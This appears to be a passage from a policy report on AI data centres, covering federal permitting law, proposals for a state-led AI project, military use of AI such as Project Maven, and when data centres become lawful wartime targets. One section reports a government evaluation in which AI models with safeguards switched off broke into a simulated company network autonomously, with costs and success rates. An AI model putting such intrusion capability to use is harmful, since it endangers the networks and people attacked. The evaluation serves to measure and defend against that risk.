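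Developers have also proposed at least 17 data centre campuses on ordinary federal land in six western states, according to Groetzinger (2026), *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*. Together with 13 related projects, they would take up more than 24,000 acres. Groetzinger's organisation campaigns against such projects, but the numbers come from federal land records. In November Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon tried to ban data centres on public land through an amendment to the permitting bill, but the senators managing the debate left it off their list of amendments to be voted on.

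### The new permitting law

That bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA), became law when Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced it in September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

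BAAJA, a federal permitting law, covers many kinds of infrastructure. It limits the length and scope of federal environmental reviews, protects permits that agencies have already issued and gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026).

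It also tells federal regulators to make large data centres pay for the electricity they use and the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a sponsor, cites an estimate that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules.

An off-grid site would avoid those charges and benefit from easier pipeline approvals. Oil Change International's *How the BAAJA Could Unlock a Massive Expansion* (2026) warns that the law will lead to much more gas infrastructure for data centres. Faster pipeline approvals could well do that, but the grid charges are probably too small to matter much. If companies built 50 GW of data centres in those ten years, $55 billion would come to $1.1 billion per gigawatt, less than 4 percent of the cost of a campus. Developers have a much stronger reason to leave the grid if it would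 save them years of waiting.

Congress may already be weakening the rule on grid costs. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, which would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or other communications. The environmental law group Earthjustice warns that the exemption might cover all cloud services and AI inference, though it admits that the effect is uncertain (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The House planned to vote on the bill around December 8.

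BAAJA would help most where a project crosses federal land or needs a federal permit, so it would do little for some of the projects in this report. Stratos lies mostly on private land, and state agencies issue all the permits the governor's office lists. The opponents suing over the referendum are challenging a county decision in state court, so the new federal deadline should not affect their suit. The obstacle to Project Jupiter's pipeline was also a state decision.

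Other bills would go further in both directions:

- The Protect American AI Act would shield data centre permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews. A House committee delayed its vote in March (Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026)).
- The DATA Act would exempt privately built power systems from some federal rules if they had no grid connection at all. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* doubts that every data centre could accept that condition. It would also discourage the safest design, which combines on-site power with a grid connection.
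- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop all new data centres until Congress has passed laws to protect the public from AI. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) in March. A House version followed in June and went to committee (LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)).

### Should Washington lead an AI project?

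In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, before China does. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give these companies' orders its highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill them before others.

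In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take a leading role in developing AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no start-up should control a technology that might decide wars. He also wanted the largest AI sites built in the United States instead of the Gulf, where a foreign government could seize the chips or steal the model weights.

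Aschenbrenner argued that American gas could power these sites. He calculated that the Marcellus and Utica fields produced enough to generate about 150 GW, or 250 GW with more efficient plants, and that a 100 GW site would need about 1,200 new wells. His fuel estimate is reasonable. At the heat rate used for Project Jupiter, a 100 GW site would burn 16 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 15 percent of what the lower 48 states produce.

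Project Jupiter's missing pipeline and the long waits for turbines show that a lack of fuel in the ground has not been the main obstacle. A priority rating could move a government project to the front of the queue for turbines, but it would not increase turbine production. Utilities would wait longer, and households would eventually be affected.

Security is the best argument for a state-led project. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, think companies may need the government's help to vet their staff. The government could also pay for the stored fuel, second pipeline and guards that a company in a hurry might leave out. But it could require many of these things without owning the site, by making them conditions of a lease or contract.

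Cost is a strong argument against a government-run project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. By Epoch AI's estimate, that would buy a little more than 1 GW of AI computing. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would cost $3 trillion, about three years of American military spending. Private investors are already paying for many gigawatts, so the government would have to either replace their money or take over what they have built. Either course could lead to disputes over control that slow the work.

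Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object for a different reason. They think a national race to superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage, and that China would easily notice a huge project in the desert. Aschenbrenner would reply, correctly, that China will spy on the companies anyway, but an openly declared race would make it easier for China's leaders to justify an attack. It would also give a few officials control of extremely powerful AI, with fewer outsiders able to object than if several companies were competing.

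Congress has not created the programme the commission proposed. Two months after the proposal, Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but private investors were to provide its $500 billion. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI companies' models. In his order he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is for scientific research and does not put the leading AI companies under government control.

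The US government's own AI machines are much smaller than the largest private ones. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia and Oracle would help build it. A 1 GW campus could hold more than four times as many chips. For now, the government has more influence as a customer and regulator than as an owner. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier may resist its terms.

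## Does military use turn a data centre into a weapon, or into a lawful target?

A data centre is not a weapon, but in wartime it can become a lawful target if an armed force is using it to fight. Lawyers disagree about how far the civilian services in the same building should protect it. The best publicly documented military uses of AI need only a small part of a gigawatt site's capacity. The largest sites matter mainly for training better models and running them on a huge scale.

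### Two routes from chips to military power

An armed force can get more out of AI by training a better model or by running more copies of the one it has. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing an aircraft, and running models to flying the fleet. The comparison understates how easily a model spreads, because an air force has to build every aircraft, while anyone with the weights can copy a finished model in minutes. The number of copies in use therefore depends on how many chips are free to run them.

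Suppose again that each of the 460,000 chips at a 1 GW site produces a thousand words a second, and that one copy of a model working on a task writes 50 words a second. The site could then run

460 million ÷ 50 = 9.2 million copies

at once, or about seven for every person on active duty in the American armed forces. No military has publicly described a use for that many.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for things analysts would otherwise find by eye. It can also search satellite images, sensor data and social media, KUER reports. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is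 becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Maven had its largest test in the American air war against Iran. Senior officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the military used Maven to help plan and coordinate 13,000 airstrikes in 38 days, and that its users got through 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word. That rate works out at

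20 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = 231,000 tokens a second.

If a chip handles a thousand tokens a second, Maven would need 231 chips, or just over three Blackwell racks. A more cautious estimate, which assumes 100 tokens a second per chip and a peak five times the average, gives about 11,600 chips in 160 racks, drawing 21 MW. That is still only 2.5 percent of the racks in a 1 GW campus. The token count probably leaves out the software that scans video, so the true figure could be higher.

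Heavy use does not prove that Maven works well. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day. It assumes that Maven was central to this pace, which is plausible, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

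One of the buildings hit on the first day was a primary school in Minab that had reportedly once been part of a military complex. More than 170 people died, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation held the United States responsible. If the planners relied on old information about the building, more computing would have sped up their work without preventing the mistake.

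AI also helps with logistics planning. During the war, technology experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and built prototypes of dozens of apps, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Such work could run at a remote site because a planner can wait a second for an answer, but a drone that has to recognise a vehicle while the enemy is jamming its radio needs a chip on board.

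### What does a cyberattack cost?

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the cost of one kind of attack by telling OpenAI's models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that there were 12 runs and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

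At the median cost, $1 million would pay for

$1,000,000 ÷ $168 = 5,952 runs,

or about 6,000. If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, each run uses at most 56 hours of one chip's time. All 6,000 runs together would then take up a 1 GW campus for less than 45 minutes.

A million dollars would not buy 6,000 break-ins at real companies, though. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so they did not refuse the work as the public versions should. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In a real campaign, the first few attacks would alert defenders, who could fix the flaw before the next thousand. Twelve runs are also a small sample, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still have a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12.

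Other tests suggest that AI still can't successfully attack harder targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the top category. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that there was no single answer to whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

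The Zero Energy test also shows why training matters more than the number of copies. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so running thousands more copies of it might have achieved nothing. The AI Security Institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's earlier and easier network test, but that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Training is also far more expensive than a single attack. A hypothetical training run on 200,000 chips for 100 days would cost $1.44 billion at $3 per chip-hour, the same as 8.6 million attack runs against Zero Energy. But once the model exists, an attacker can run it on a few rented servers. A very large site would help in operations only if the attacker wanted to run many thousands of copies at once.

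Armed forces say much less about using AI in their own cyber operations than about Maven, so the test is evidence of what they could do but a poor guide to their current use of AI.

### Who can cut off access?

The operator of a data centre or model can grant, refuse or change a customer's access. OpenAI, for example, restricts help with cyber tasks more tightly for accounts it considers risky. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

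An operator can also cut off a military customer without anyone damaging the data centre. In October 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from some of its cloud services. The unit had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt.

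At a remote site, the developer, the tenant that runs the chips and the AI company that owns the weights may share this control, so a government that wanted guaranteed access would need terms binding all three.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how much control an AI company should have over its own model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth still planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, and it was reportedly in use during the war with Iran.

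Two courts have since reached different conclusions about two versions of the label, each based on a different law. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger in itself.

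Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warns that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

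The majority's concern applies to any supplier that can alter or withdraw a model during an operation, so it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy on its own servers. The Pentagon would still depend on the supplier for new versions, and the supplier could still ask for a contract that limits how the model is used.

### Can a government take over a data centre?

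Governments have some power to make suppliers fill their orders first, but their power to seize a data centre is less certain. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. The Act also allowed the government to requisition property until that power lapsed in the 1950s. A separate law on military conscription lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory defence order, and another lets the president take control of communications facilities in a war. Courts have not decided whether either law covers an AI data centre.

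The American constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Courts can also block a seizure that no law authorises, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when President Truman took over steel mills during the Korean War. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property under emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.

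A foreign host state may requisition an American company's data centre. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) says that the company might then bring a claim under its contract or an investment treaty. But many treaties excuse measures that a state takes for its own security, so the company could lose both the site and the claim.

A government that seized the building would still need the engineers, the software and the model weights to run an AI service, and encrypted weights are useless without the keys. A priority order would usually be more practical. If Maven needs 160 racks, a campus with 6,400 could supply them without turning away many customers. An order for computing is also a smaller demand than an order to remove a model's restrictions, and it is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act covers the second.

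### When may an enemy attack?

The law of armed conflict divides objects into two groups. Nobody may attack *civilian objects*, but an enemy may attack *military objectives*. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for a military objective, and an object must pass both parts at the time of the attack:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
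2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law, and the Pentagon's manual uses it.

For data centres, the important words are "use", meaning current use, and "purpose", meaning intended future use. Just Security's analysis finds the first part of the test fairly easy to meet. A site that processes intelligence or runs targeting software meets it, while one that only stores park rangers' personnel files does not. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough by itself, because the object attacked has to be serving the military.

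The second part depends more on the situation. The advantage has to be concrete, so the hope that a strike might prove useful is not enough. The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether a building is a military objective must treat it as civilian.

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of *proportionality* requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible *precautions* to reduce that harm, such as using a cyberattack to cut off the military's access instead of bombing the building. Only foreseeable harm counts, such as the deaths of patients when a hospital's systems fail. Inconvenience, such as customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day, does not count.

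These rules govern fighting once an armed conflict exists. If a state bombed a rival's AI site in peacetime, as MAIM's supporters imagine, lawyers would first ask whether the attacking state had any right to use force.

### Three kinds of site

| Site | Is it a military objective? | What still limits an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No military work | No | A deliberate attack is unlawful |
| Military and civilian work | Yes, if the military work passes both parts of the test | Proportionality and precautions, though lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm |
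| Built for defence work | Almost certainly, once it is in use | Harm to people and property nearby |

Stratos has no announced defence customer and would be in the first row if it opened as a purely commercial campus. O'Leary's "Utah National Security" cap would not change that, but it might help an enemy argue that the site had a military purpose. Hickey and colleagues advise companies in conflict zones to publicise the civilian nature of their buildings, and a developer who wants the national security label does the reverse. A signed defence contract would strengthen the capability claim, but carrying out the defence work would weaken the site's legal protection.

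Training sites are harder to classify. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, helped train Claude, and The Intercept (2026) asks whether that makes it the equivalent of a bomb factory. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, past training is not enough to make a site a lawful target, because destroying it would not affect a model already in use. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a site could be targetable if it were currently training a model used in military operations, for instance to improve how the model classifies objects.

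A site training a general model for millions of customers, one of which will probably be the military, falls between these cases. Its contribution to the fighting seems too uncertain to pass the test, though a government that feared the model would probably disagree.

Sites with both military and civilian users cause the sharpest dispute. Suppose the military uses 160 of a campus's 6,400 racks, in a building that also houses civilian racks. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so the attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count them. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, such as those in a hospital that depends on the building.

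Striking a data centre would bring little military advantage if the military using it could move its work to another site in minutes. Klonowska and Schmitt think even an attack on backed-up data offers a definite advantage, though a limited one. That view seems generous to the attacker when the military using the site loses almost nothing. A limited advantage would also justify less civilian harm.

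A site built for defence work has the least protection. Kalpouzos says a data centre supporting the Pentagon's shared cloud contract is a lawful target. Building it in a remote area puts fewer civilians at risk, but for that reason an attack would more easily pass the proportionality test. An on-site gas plant that powers military servers could become a target for the same reason as the servers.

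A data centre's staff normally remain civilians, whom an enemy may not deliberately attack. They lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might claim that engineers who refine a model for identifying targets are taking a direct part.

### Were the 2026 strikes lawful?

Lawyers disagree about whether Iran's strikes on the AWS sites were lawful, partly because nobody has shown publicly what the buildings were used for. Iran said the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities, but offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

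In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) call the strikes likely war crimes. They see no sign that the buildings hosted military AI. They also argue that the strikes might have been unlawful even if the buildings hosted some military work, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building.

Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They write that the strikes broke the law if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to get one, but that the public evidence does not allow a final judgement. They think it unlikely that the American military kept its most sensitive work there, since its contractors must normally store its data in the United States or on its bases. They see running AI close to the fighting, to reduce delay, as a more likely use. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) likewise accepts that support for military AI could make a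 data centre a target, but finds that the public record does not establish that these strikes were lawful.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that American policy made civilian AI sites in the Gulf inseparable from military operations. It cites reports that Claude, which runs on AWS, helped identify targets in Iran. But AWS has data centres in dozens of countries, so this does not show that any of the work took place in the buildings Iran hit.

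Iran's own explanation for the strikes may count against it. In one English translation, state television said the aim was "to identify the role" of the data centres. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a target's role before attacking it. The Intercept's translation says Iran wanted to "highlight" their role, which would not be an admission that Iran didn't know it. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful under either translation, because Iran had to treat the buildings as civilian unless it had good reason to believe otherwise.

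The same test applies to American and Israeli forces, which reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5. Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge those attacks, though they think such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

### Would separate buildings protect civilians?

Armed forces must take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack. Moffet and Travers take this to mean that states should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. Klonowska and Schmitt also describe less demanding options. A state could put only its classified work in separate buildings or portable units, or at least keep military work off servers that hospitals and banks rely on.

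Some military computing is already kept separate from civilian computing. South Korea has a data centre for defence documents and plans, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, and Amazon and Oracle have similar arrangements. But Google says that even some top secret work can run in its ordinary managed data centres.

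The United States could afford separate sites for military computing. Suppose its armed forces need 20 MW of AI computing in peacetime and 100 MW in a major war. On shared sites, they could rent the extra 80 MW when war came. Separate sites would have to be ready in advance, and at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, 100 MW would cost $3 billion. A second site, in case the enemy destroyed the first, would double that to $6 billion. This is about 0.6 percent of a year's American military spending, though the chips would need replacing every few years and most would be little used in peacetime. A small country might not be able to afford it.

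Separating military from civilian use is harder for companies. Hickey and colleagues say it is often not feasible at present, because a government may buy the same commercial service as other customers. Israel has argued that big technology companies offer it computing that state data centres could not.

Housing military work in separate buildings helps only if the attacker can tell the buildings apart and cares about the difference. No one has shown that the AWS sites Iran attacked did military work, so putting Pentagon systems elsewhere might not have saved them. Outsiders cannot easily check what a cloud building does, and León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, told The Intercept that even the provider may not know. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and aid organisations as protected, but it would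 not settle the status of a building that also served an army.

Separation would still help against an enemy that tried to follow the law, and it would make an unlawful attack harder to excuse. The cheapest useful step may be to move military fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job, to a defence site. Fine-tuning needs far fewer chips than the original training, and moving it would remove Kalpouzos's argument for attacking the commercial campus.

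At a remote site, however, putting military servers in a separate building may not be enough to protect the civilian ones. If both share one gas plant, an enemy could lawfully attack the plant to stop the military work, subject to proportionality, and the civilian servers would lose power too. The military building would need its own power supply, or preferably its own campus.
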